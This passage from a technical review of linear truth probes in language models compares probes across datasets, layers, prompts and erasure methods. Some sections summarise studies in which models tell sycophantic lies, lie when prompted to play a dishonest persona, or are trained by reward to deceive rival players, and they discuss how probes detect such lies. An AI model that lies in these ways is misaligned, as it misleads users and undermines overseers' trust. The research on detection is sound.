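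The researchers built the other two datasets to be difficult for existing probes. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice science and maths questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The model's reply is a sycophantic lie if it switched from its original answer to the user's. In the matching honest case, the question and biography are the same but the user prefers the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. True statements then count as lies because they violate the user's expectation.

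Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's datasets and on some of the older lying datasets, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying.

The expectation-inverted result is harder to interpret than the sycophancy result because it depends on the definition of a lie. A probe that detects literal truth should get the labels backwards and have an AUROC near 0, while one that detects compliance with the user's expectation should have an AUROC near 1. A value near 0.5 fits neither prediction. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies and tested on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.28, so its scores were partly reversed.

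A single probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. The paper concludes that a general direction exists and that the pairwise failures occur because the individual probes recover it incompletely.

### How far the weighted cosine predicts transfer

In this study, the plain cosine between probes was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs that transferred well. It did not distinguish cases such as a definitional probe with an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements and a sycophancy probe with an AUROC of 0.60 on definitional ones. Plain cosine accounted for 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the covariance-weighted cosine, which is the correlation between the two probes' scores, accounted for 98%. The paper therefore attributes the correlation of 0.59 in Azizian and colleagues' study to the limits of plain cosine.

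Ying and colleagues confirmed the 98% figure with a stricter split of the data. They trained the probes and estimated the covariance on one half of each target dataset, then measured AUROC on the other half. The correlations between coordinates were essential, because a version that used only each coordinate's variance accounted for 44%, about as much as plain cosine similarity in the same test.

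These figures overstate how much the measure can forecast, because it needs a reference probe trained on the target's own labels. For balanced classes, Ying and colleagues prove that the weighted cosine approaches

s / √(4 + s²)

as the reference probe's separation of the target classes becomes perfect. Here s is the transferred probe's separation of true from false examples on the target data, in within-class standard deviations. For Gaussian scores, the AUROC also depends on s alone. At s = 1, the weighted cosine is 0.45 and the AUROC is 0.76. At s = 2, they are 0.71 and 0.92.

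The same expression, s/√(4 + s²), is the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true/false labels. A near-perfect reference probe gives almost the same score to every true example and a different, almost constant score to every false one, so its scores are nearly a copy of the labels. In the Llama-3.3-70B truth datasets, the best direction separated the two groups by 88 to 478 standard deviations on the data used to fit it. Thousands of dimensions probably make such a close fit easy. The 98% result therefore shows little more than that a probe's performance on half of the target data predicts its performance on the other half. The labels needed to compute the weighted cosine could instead be used to test the probe directly.

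The result is more useful as an explanation. It shows that the near-zero cosines between definitional, empirical and similar probes come largely from directions in which the activations hardly vary. But it can't settle whether sycophantic lying has a separate representation, because a low weighted cosine is just another way of expressing that transfer failed. Ying and colleagues suggest obtaining the reference direction without labels, which would make real forecasts possible. That direction would have to separate the target classes well, or the relationship between weighted cosine and AUROC would weaken.

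### What a joint probe proves

One direction can work across all domains even when the domains represent truth in unrelated directions. Suppose ten datasets have differences of means δ₁, …, δ₁₀. A joint direction w with w·δᵢ = 1 for every dataset has to satisfy ten equations in 8,192 unknowns, which is possible whenever the ten differences are linearly independent. If they are all perpendicular, a weighted sum of them is a solution.

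How well the sum works depends on how much noise it picks up. Suppose seven datasets have perpendicular truth directions, each with s = 5 on its own dataset, and the noise is equal along all seven. The sum then has s = 5/√7 ≈ 1.9 on every dataset, which gives an AUROC of 0.91. If each dataset's activations instead hardly vary along the other six directions, the sum works almost as well as the dataset's own direction.

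Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate weight vectors, and slightly worse than each task's own probe. They regard this as confirmation that the directions are nearly perpendicular. But the earlier example of seven datasets with one shared difference of means gives the same result. Its jointly trained probe is exactly the average of the separate probes and has an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.99 for each dataset's own probe. Good joint performance is therefore compatible with both completely separate and completely shared truth directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* notes that its general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. The paper also extracts several perpendicular general directions, which raises further questions about repeated probing.

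Testing a joint probe on a dataset left out of its training is more informative. Cho and colleagues ran this test on SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA and FEVER (factual claims). They compared a probe trained only on TruthfulQA with probes trained on three datasets other than the target. The table gives the average AUROC over the three targets.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets, target left out |
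|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Training never included the target dataset, so a sum of unrelated directions could not produce the gains in the last five models. The gains are good evidence that the question-answering datasets share some structure that TruthfulQA alone doesn't identify. The GPT-2 models gained little, but they are smaller than the others and are also the only ones without instruction tuning, so the cause is unclear.

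Cho and colleagues also left HaluEval, the hardest case, out of the average because its format is so different. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, although probes trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.08. Cho and colleagues describe the truth direction as present but "pointed elsewhere". However, an unrelated direction would normally score about 0.5, well above 0.18. Under Ying and colleagues' formula, an AUROC of 0.18 corresponds to a weighted cosine of about −0.54. The TruthfulQA probe must therefore respond to something that accompanies correct answers in one dataset and incorrect answers in the other. Plain cosine barely reflects this relationship, and taking its absolute value removes the sign.

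Azizian and colleagues' joint probes did much worse on tasks left out of training. Their tasks were more varied than Cho and colleagues', and their labels came from the model's own answers, while Cho and colleagues used ready-made correct and incorrect answers. Either difference could explain the disagreement. A researcher could separate the two by using both kinds of label on the same questions.

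### Layers, instructions and context

Truth directions can also change from layer to layer when the statements stay the same. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements about cities and on arithmetic. At layer 8, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was almost perfect on its own data, but its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative statements worked on both.

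The balance between the two directions in the truth plane explains this change. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction t_G for 9%. If the two are perpendicular, this implies a cosine of about −0.6 between the affirmative and negated truth directions. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, which implies a cosine of 0, and in later layers t_G dominated. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure found by Bürger and colleagues reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing. If probes trained on different datasets also come from different layers, an effect of depth could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the dataset.

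Instructions have a similar effect. Poulis and colleagues placed the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. Probes trained on these prompts had low cosine similarity to probes trained on the bare statements, but probes trained under differently worded instructions had high cosine similarity to one another. The instruction also changed which tasks appeared to share a representation. Adding it let probes trained on arithmetic transfer almost perfectly to simple, negated and paired city statements, whereas they had limited success on city statements without it. Which combinations of tasks benefited varied between model families.

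No prompt produced good transfer to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. Even a probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of only about 0.75, and a probe trained on two-city lists scored about 0.6 on it. Performance dropped as soon as the list contained three cities. A low cosine with a counting probe is weak evidence of a separate truth representation, because the model may not have worked out the answer. This may also help reconcile other results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* reports that probes trained on simple statements work on logical variations and question answering, but Poulis and colleagues note that transfer was weaker on the more complex question sets and suspect that difficulty is the reason.

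In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the effect of adding relevant text, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, before a statement. They instructed the model to support each statement in one prompt and refute it in another, and subtracted the activation for the false reply from the activation for the true one. The resulting vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closer together in the middle layers, but the angle between them never reached zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the angle was smallest around layer 15. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training caused a larger change than context that agreed with it.

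These angles probably exaggerate the change in the general truth direction, because each vector comes from a single pair of prompts. If two vectors have the same truth component, and each also contains independent noise as long as that component, their cosine is 0.5 (60 degrees). Averaging the vectors over many statements before measuring the angle would remove most of this noise. The difference between the angles for contradictory and supportive context is more informative than either angle alone, although contradictory context could also make the vectors noisier.

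### Refitted and frozen probes

The cosine similarity between two trained probes can change because the activations changed or because training produced a different direction. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, separates these possibilities with a game. A prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could track either one.

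The difference appears with rivals, where the two labels are opposites. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned to lie to every rival, a probe trained on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may read a stored copy of the bit from the prompt. But the result shows that the model had not erased the information. Jayabahu notes a similar problem with negation, where affirmative statements alone can't separate t_G from t_P.

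Cosine similarity is a poor guide to this failure. In four models trained by reward to play the game, the final-layer cosine between the probe trained on allies and the probe trained on both groups was 0.53 to 0.59. That is higher than most of the cosines between Azizian and colleagues' tasks, yet two such probes can rank the same conversations in opposite orders.

Jayabahu also gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions for deceiving rivals and used one as a reference. Refitting the ally-only probe for each of the other 14 gave AUROCs on rival conversations from 0.080 to 1.000. A frozen probe, trained only on the reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified the ally conversations perfectly. Someone who looked only at the refitted probes would conclude that the wording of the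 prompt had reversed the model's representation of truth.

A refitted probe sometimes does better than a frozen one. When the model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a frozen probe from the original game fell to 0.282 in one Gemma model, while a refitted one reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting both scores. If only the frozen probe works, the original direction is still usable and refitting has found a different one. If only the refitted probe works, as in this Gemma model, the information is still present but the original direction no longer decodes it correctly.

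### Which conclusions a low cosine supports

A low cosine similarity between two probes' weight vectors shows that the vectors differ, provided that probes retrained on the same dataset agree much more closely. One probe may still work on the other's data, and a single direction may still work for both datasets. The explanations below require different checks.

| Possible reason for a low cosine | Check |
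|---|---|
| Noise in the trained probes | Cosine between probes from separate samples of one dataset |
| Differences in directions where the activations hardly vary | Transfer AUROC, or the covariance-weighted cosine |
| Corrections for different noise | Cosine between differences of means |
| Different directions in one shared subspace | Span test on a target dataset, repeated with differences of means |
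| Different layers or prompts | Same layer and prompt template for both datasets |
| A label that coincides with truth in one dataset | Examples on which that label and truth disagree |

If none of these accounts for the low cosine, separate representations become the more likely explanation. The most direct next step would be to repeat Azizian and colleagues' span test with differences of means and compare the result to the target dataset's own difference-of-means probe. If the datasets share a subspace, the two should perform about equally well. Lee and colleagues' cosine of 0.12 between such directions doesn't rule out a shared subspace, because even perpendicular directions can lie in the same small subspace.

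## Sets of orthogonal truth probes extracted one after another

A researcher can also produce perpendicular truth probes on purpose, by probing a single dataset repeatedly. After each fit, the researcher projects out the probe's unit direction w, replacing every activation x with

x − (w·x)w,

before fitting the next probe. Weight along an earlier direction has no effect, because the activations no longer vary along it, and the usual fitting methods leave such weight at zero. Every pair of probes therefore has a cosine of 0 by construction, and the cosine can't show whether twenty of them detect twenty features or one.

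The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to remove information such as gender from word vectors. Truth researchers are often more interested in the directions it removes. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) reports that a second truth probe, perpendicular to the first, still beat chance, and infers that truth lies in a subspace. That result is weak evidence on its own, because a second perpendicular probe can also work when the data contain only one difference between true and false statements, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

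### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known method for extracting probes one after another uses no labels. It builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues designed to find truth from logical consistency alone (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022). They write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and save the activations x⁺ and x⁻. They then subtract the average "Yes" activation from every x⁺ and the average "No" activation from every x⁻, because otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.

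The probe converts each activation into a probability p that the text is true. Training minimizes the average of

[p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term pushes one probability in each pair towards zero. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues report the accuracy of whichever labeling works better.

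Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for supervised logistic regression. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Nothing in the loss is specific to truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is the wording. The search then tends to find the next most prominent difference, whether or not it reflects knowledge.

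### Twenty directions from one search

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, ran CCS 20 times, requiring each direction to be perpendicular to all earlier ones. The experiments used the 11-billion-parameter version of UnifiedQA and GPT-J, on datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. For UnifiedQA, with all its datasets combined, the first direction was 92% accurate and the second 91%. Average accuracy declined only slightly over the 20 rounds.

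Without the orthogonality constraint, searches from ten random starting points on a single dataset found fairly similar directions, so the variety in the set came from the constraint.

As a control, Roger tested random directions without any training. They averaged 75% on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better of two labelings helps, but it can't explain a figure this high unless truth is very prominent. If the noise is Gaussian and spread over many dimensions, the average accuracy of random directions is

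1/2 + arctan(r)/π,

where r is the length of the truth difference divided by the typical length of the noise. An average of 75% means that r is 1, so truth accounts for about half of the variation in the differences between paired activations. When one signal is that strong, many unrelated-looking directions will pick it up.

Roger argued that the 20 candidates make a model's beliefs harder to identify. Sums of candidates often work well too, and specifying which of the 20 to include in a sum takes 20 bits of information, whereas choosing a single candidate takes about four. But the number of bits matters only if the candidates give different answers. In a reply to the post, a CCS author asked how many of the directions are functionally different, and guessed that many planes can separate the true and false clusters because the clusters are far apart.

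When Roger projected out the difference of means δ instead of the first CCS direction, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that removing δ has this effect for any two-class label, so the drop is not evidence for the CCS author's interpretation that there is functionally one truth-like feature. Another commenter showed the same drop on synthetic data with two predictive dimensions. So neither 20 nor one can be taken as the number of truth features.

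### A label-free basis in one calculation

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) replace the repeated search with a single calculation. They look for directions along which the differences x⁺ − x⁻ vary more than the activations do. This is an eigenvalue problem whose solution is a complete set of perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly the pairs contrast along each one.

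On Llama-2-7B, this method separated features that CCS had mixed up. On COPA, a dataset of everyday causes and effects, CCS had a median accuracy of 55%. This method's top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, and its second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. On city statements that varied in both country and negation, the top direction separated true from false, the second separated statements by whether the claim without "not" was true, and the third separated affirmative from negated. The second direction is the polarity-sensitive direction t_P, described differently.

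These three directions have cosines of 0 with one another, as Roger's 20 do, yet they clearly do different things.

### Why erasing takes one step or many

Ravfogel and colleagues ran INLP for 35 rounds on word vectors. A linear gender classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, and they concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated the experiment and found that a single projection along the difference of means achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP used a support vector machine, whose direction depends mainly on the points near the boundary between the classes, so removing that direction can leave most of the other points well separated. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also reproduced INLP's other effects on the word vectors by adding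 random projections to their single one, which suggests that many of INLP's extra directions had little to do with gender.

LEACE is the erasure method that makes the smallest average change to the activations while equalizing the class means. For a true/false label, its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance. LEACE measures each activation along Σ⁻¹δ, the logistic regression direction in the Gaussian case, but subtracts along δ. In the two-coordinate example, δ is (2, 0) and the logistic regression direction is (1, −0.8), so the activation (x₁, x₂) becomes (0.8x₂, x₂). The first coordinate keeps only what the second one predicts about it, which contains nothing about truth. INLP would both measure and subtract along (1, −0.8), which removes only part of the difference.

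The gap between INLP and LEACE widens with more classes. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance.

### How one difference supports many probes

When the k extracted probes have cosines c₁, …, c_k with δ, projecting them all out leaves a gap of length

‖δ‖ √(1 − c₁² − … − c_k²).

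Removing twenty perpendicular probes that each have a cosine of 0.1 with δ therefore leaves 89% of the gap. Such probes can still be accurate if the dimensions are highly correlated. Roger gives an extreme example in which every true statement lies at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1). The coordinates are then perpendicular probes that each classify every statement correctly. With 100 coordinates, each has a cosine of exactly 0.1 with δ. Removing 20 of them doesn't affect the accuracy of the rest, while removing δ puts both groups at the same point.

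A small sample has a similar effect even when the dimensions are uncorrelated. Suppose that the noise has variance 1 in each of 4,096 dimensions, δ has length 2, and the researcher estimates δ from 500 true and 500 false statements. Sampling error contributes about four times as much to the estimate's squared length as δ does, so the cosine between the estimate and δ is only 0.44. Projecting out the estimate reduces the length of δ from 2 to 1.79. The best possible probe would still have an AUROC of 0.90 on new statements, compared with 0.92 before the projection.

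On the original 1,000 statements, by contrast, the gap would be exactly zero. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that a fully fitted logistic regression probe has, by construction, an AUROC of 0.5 on the data used for erasure, so this result is not evidence about new data. A fair test trains the new probe on some fresh statements and scores it on other fresh statements.

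He and colleagues also found that erased information can survive within subgroups. After they used LEACE to erase one attribute from image embeddings, linear probes could still detect it among images that shared another label. The same problem arises when truth is erased from a balanced set of affirmative and negated statements, where δ is twice the general truth direction t_G. Erasing δ reduces a probe trained on the whole set to chance but leaves t_P, so a probe trained only on the affirmative statements still works. Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased information. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still identified gender with 85% accuracy.

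### Directions for every domain and for one domain

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* uses INLP in two stages to separate widely shared truth directions from narrow ones. In the first stage, the researchers trained a probe on all their domains together in Llama-3.3-70B, projected out its direction, and repeated the process. The first five directions, all orthogonal to one another, had high accuracy in every domain. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

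The researchers then removed further directions shared by smaller groups of domains and finally ran INLP on each domain separately. Most directions from this last stage were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others. The paper's main text lists 14 directions extracted before the last stage, but captions in the appendix give 21 and 22.

The researchers stopped at five general directions while the fifth still worked in every domain tested, so five is not an estimate of how many general truth dimensions exist. For a later experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model, they extracted ten. All five come from the same pooled labels, so they may all detect the same signal. The narrow directions are better evidence of a real difference because their probes behave differently, failing on statements from other domains. Even so, a narrow direction could track a quirk of wording in one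 dataset's false statements instead of a special kind of truth.

The same paper looks for directions between these extremes by selective erasure. The researchers used LEACE to erase one truth type at a time, retrained the probes for all domains on the altered activations, and tested every probe on every domain. Performance on the erased domain dropped to chance, as LEACE's theorem predicts, while probes for the other domains stayed near perfect on their own data. But erasure changed how the probes transferred between domains. A retrained probe could still work well in some of the other domains and fail completely in others, depending on both the erased domain and the training domain.

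The successful transfers show that some directions separate true from false in two domains but not in the erased one. To estimate how common such directions are, the researchers divided the activation space into hypothetical subspaces, each shared by a particular set of domains, and fitted the size of each subspace to the transfer results. The largest subspaces were shared by three to six domains.

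That estimate depends on the assumption that erasing a domain destroys every direction it shares with others. For a true/false label, LEACE removes only one direction. Suppose the erased domain has δ = (1, 0) and another has δ = (1, 0.2). After erasure, the second domain keeps a difference of (0, 0.2), and a probe can still separate true from false perfectly if the noise along that difference is small enough. This would count as a separate subspace under the model, although the two original differences were only 11 degrees apart.

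### Counting distinct candidates

For most purposes, two probes count as one if they would give the same answers on any statement of interest. Researchers can check this by comparing the probes' scores or true-or-false classifications, or by measuring the gain from combining the probes. Neither accuracy alone nor the angle between the probes is enough to establish it.

Correlating two probes' scores on new statements, separately for true and false statements, removes the effect of the label. The correlation can still be high because both probes respond to topic, or because the test set includes no statements on which they differ.

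Two accurate probes will agree on most statements even if their errors are independent. Roger's first two UnifiedQA directions are 92% and 91% accurate, so their verdicts must agree on at least 83% of statements and could agree on up to 99%. Independent errors would give 84% agreement, so an observed 85% would be close to the minimum. It is more informative to measure how often both are wrong, which would be about 0.7% of statements if their errors were independent and 8% if the second direction repeated every error of the first.

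A more direct check uses statements chosen to separate the candidates. In an experiment from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, the text included the views of Alice, an anti-capitalist character who answers every question about companies wrongly and all others correctly. About half of the CCS-type probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the truth. Only questions about companies distinguish these probes from the ones that learned the truth. Negated statements similarly distinguish t_G from t_P. This check misses any difference the researcher has not thought to test.

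A researcher can train a classifier on both probes' scores and test whether it outperforms the better probe alone on new data. An alternative, adapted from He and colleagues' test for leftover information, is to group statements by whether the first probe classifies them as true or false, then measure the second probe's AUROC within each group. This alternative is too lenient. Even an exact copy of the first probe would pass, because among statements classified as true, those with higher scores are still more likely to be true.

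The table shows the results of these tests on three invented pairs of probes, with equal numbers of true and false statements. The probes in the first pair read the same signal with independent noise, and the other two pairs have no noise.

| Pair of probes | Correlation of scores | Agreement on statements chosen to separate them | AUROC of the better probe, then of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy readings of one signal | 0.50 | 73%, as on all statements | 0.92, 0.98 |
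| t_G and t_P, tested on affirmative statements | 1.00 | 0% on negated statements | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Truth and Alice's opinion, with 10% of statements about companies | 0.80 | 0% on statements about companies | 1.00, 1.00 |

The correlation and the combined classifier both rank the pairs in reverse order. The two readings of one signal have the lowest correlation, which is zero within the true statements, and they are the only pair that improves when combined, because averaging reduces the noise. Combining can also improve results when the second score only corrects noise in the first, as in the two-coordinate example. If one probe is already perfect on the test data, adding another cannot improve the result, however different it is.

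The model could produce the scores in the first row by computing truth twice, separately and with independent errors, or by having one truth signal that the two probes read with noise. Scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Intervening on one direction and observing the effects might, although a probe can put large weight on directions that barely affect the output, which *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls dead weight.

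## Measured overlap between whole subspaces

Principal angles and related measures let a researcher compare two sets of truth probes without first matching individual probes across the sets. Very few studies have applied them to truth. Park and colleagues provide the fullest measurement, comparing a subspace for the correct answer to a question with one for the answer the model gives. Research on refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user says) includes similar measurements, with more checks on noise. No one seems to have published the principal angles between truth subspaces from different datasets, although measuring them would be the most direct test of whether the datasets share a truth subspace.

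### Correct answers and chosen answers

Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct multiple-choice questions with three or four options. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the activations at the last token before the model names an option. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. Each question appeared with its options in several orders, so neither probe could succeed by favouring one position. On TruthfulQA, Llama chose the correct option 56.7% of the time, while its knowledge probe identified it 76.3% of the time.

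A classifier for four options has four weight vectors, but adding the same vector to all of them never changes its choice. Park and colleagues therefore subtracted the average weight vector, which leaves a subspace of at most three dimensions. They compared the knowledge and prediction subspaces on TruthfulQA, GSM8k (maths problems) and BBH-Algorithmic (reasoning puzzles). The mean principal angle between the subspaces rose from 60–80 degrees in the middle layers to about chance level in later ones, while CKA stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, well above chance.

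These subspaces differ from the truth plane of t_G and t_P. A direction in the knowledge subspace might represent "the second option is correct", which is a fact about the list of options rather than any single statement.

Park and colleagues also measured the angle between the prediction subspace and the directions that the model's output layer uses to score the option symbols. The angle fell to 65–70 degrees in the later layers, so the method can detect partial overlap there. This supports the late-layer estimates for the prediction probe.

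The estimates for the knowledge probe are less certain. The TruthfulQA training set has 2,208 prompts, including reordered versions of the same questions, and Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions. Many different weight vectors can fit so few examples equally well. Park and colleagues don't report the angle between two knowledge probes trained on different questions. If that angle were 85 degrees, an angle of 89 degrees between the knowledge and prediction subspaces would be weak evidence of a difference.

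### How the angle and CKA can both be right

Suppose a knowledge direction and a prediction direction each have a cosine of 0.1 with one strong direction in the activations, and their remaining components are perpendicular. The cosine between the two directions is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, an angle of 89.4 degrees. If the variance along the strong direction is 300 and the variance along every other direction is 1, each probe's scores have a variance of 0.01 × 300 + 0.99 = 3.99, and their covariance is 3. The correlation is 0.75, which gives a CKA of 0.57.

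A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the strong direction, and two random directions would have an average CKA below 0.01 in this example. If both probes are slightly aligned with the same strong direction, the angle between them can therefore be near the random level while their CKA is far above it.

The shared direction may not carry information about truth. Some of the CKA probably comes from questions where the model's answer matches the correct one. Recomputing CKA only on questions the model gets wrong would remove this overlap.

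### The correlation with wrong answers

Park and colleagues also tested whether the angle is related to the knowledge-prediction gap, the share of questions on which the knowledge probe and the model choose different options. They used eight benchmarks and measured the angle at the layer where the knowledge probe did best on validation data. The rank correlation was 0.976 in Llama (p = 0.001) and 0.619 in Qwen (p = 0.106). With eight benchmarks, 0.976 means the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. The Qwen result is much less certain, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.9.

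Even the Llama correlation is weak evidence that separate subspaces cause the model's errors. The prediction probe often matches the model's choice more than 90% of the time, so the gap is close to the rate at which the two probes disagree. Probes that disagree more often tend to have more dissimilar weights, whatever the cause. A third probe, trained on correct answers randomly corrupted to match the model's error rate, would be a useful control. If its angle to the knowledge probe were just as wide, label disagreement would be enough to explain the result.

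Rankings of angles close to 90 degrees can also be unreliable. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) computes an angle for each of 40 language models that grade text. On one dataset, all the angles fell between 85 and 90 degrees, and the models' ranking on one half of the data was unrelated to their ranking on the other half. The angles had a standard deviation of 1.6 degrees across models, while the bootstrap interval for a single model was 6.3 degrees wide.

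### Refusal subspaces and their stability

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, compared subspaces for different kinds of refusal. They had ChatGPT and Gemini generate 100 requests in each of five categories, such as copyright violations and deception, and used 60 per category for training. Each request appeared once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse. They subtracted one activation from the other and applied principal component analysis (PCA) to the differences to find a two-dimensional subspace for each category.

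They subtracted the average difference before the PCA. This removes the direction in which complying and refusing differ consistently, so the subspaces describe how the contrast varies between requests. The same procedure would be a poor choice for truth because, on a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statement pairs, the average difference is twice the general truth direction t_G. Subtracting it would remove t_G and leave t_P.

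Categories might look similar only because they all affect the model's decision, so Sharma and colleagues then removed directions related to that decision, a step they call residualising. They ranked the components by their correlation with the model's preference for refusing over complying, and projected out the top two. Averaged over the last 12 layers, the overlap (mean squared cosine) between categories fell from 0.83 to 0.67 in Llama-3-8B, but rose slightly in Gemma-2-9B (0.25 to 0.27) and Mistral-7B (0.30 to 0.33). A truth study could similarly project out the directions for answering "true" or "yes", though this might remove part of the truth signal.

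To test stability, they resampled the training data with replacement and repeated the whole procedure. The table compares the results with the overlap between different categories, both at the eighth layer from the output.

| Model | Overlap between refits of one category | Overlap between different categories | Second value divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
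| Gemma-2-9B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

Refits of the same category's subspace overlap hundreds of times more than random subspaces do, and Sharma and colleagues conclude from this that the subspaces are stable. But these refits overlap only somewhat more than subspaces fitted to different categories, and in Mistral the two overlaps are almost the same. Much of the apparent difference between categories could therefore be estimation noise.

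### What exists for truth across datasets

As of December 2026, no study appears to report principal angles or canonical correlations between truth subspaces fitted on different datasets. Procrustes distances between them also seem to be unreported, though this is less certain. Researchers have used principal angles to compare subspaces for other concepts. For example, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that subspaces for different semantic domains in Llama3-8B were largely separate, except for an overlap between spatial and ordinal relations.

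The closest result to a measured overlap for a truth plane compares two methods on the same data. Bürger and colleagues found that their fitted directions, t_G and t_P, closely match the first two principal components. This match implies that t_G lies within about 11 degrees of the components' plane, and t_P within about 14 degrees. The two methods therefore agree, but this doesn't show that another dataset would give the same plane.

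Park and colleagues compared datasets only by transfer, applying subspaces from one dataset to another. They replaced each activation's coordinates in the prediction subspace with scaled-up copies of its coordinates in the knowledge subspace. With subspaces from TruthfulQA, this raised agreement between the model and the knowledge probe by 5.7 percentage points on BBQ-Age, a test of age stereotypes. Many other transfers had little success, and they infer that the datasets have geometrically distinct subspaces. Measuring the angles between the datasets' subspaces would test this inference directly, since transfer can also fail because a probe's scale or thresholds don't suit the new data.

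Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy experiment is the nearest substitute. They fitted a subspace for sycophancy about each of four factual topics (geography, history, maths and science) and one for sycophancy about opinions. The overlaps below are also for the eighth layer from the output.

| Model | Average overlap between factual topics | Range | Average overlap between factual topics and opinions |
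|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.61 | 0.38–0.84 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.45 | 0.37–0.56 | 0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.43 | 0.27–0.67 | 0.21 |

Factual topics overlap more with one another than with opinions in all three models. This could reflect a shared representation of factual claims or just more similar wording. The subspaces also describe agreement with the user, which a model can express whether or not it represents the claim as false.

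### The split-half ceiling

Even two estimates of the same direction will have a cosine below 1 if they come from different samples. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the cosine between two directions with a split-half ceiling. This involves dividing the training patients into two halves, estimating the same direction in each half, and taking the cosine between the two estimates. For truth probes, this cosine is the reliability r in the formula given earlier, which can be rearranged to estimate the cosine without noise:

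corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r₁r₂).

If the observed cosine is 0.4 and both reliabilities are 0.5, the corrected cosine is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The angle falls from 66 to 37 degrees, so two probes that looked mostly different turn out to be fairly similar.

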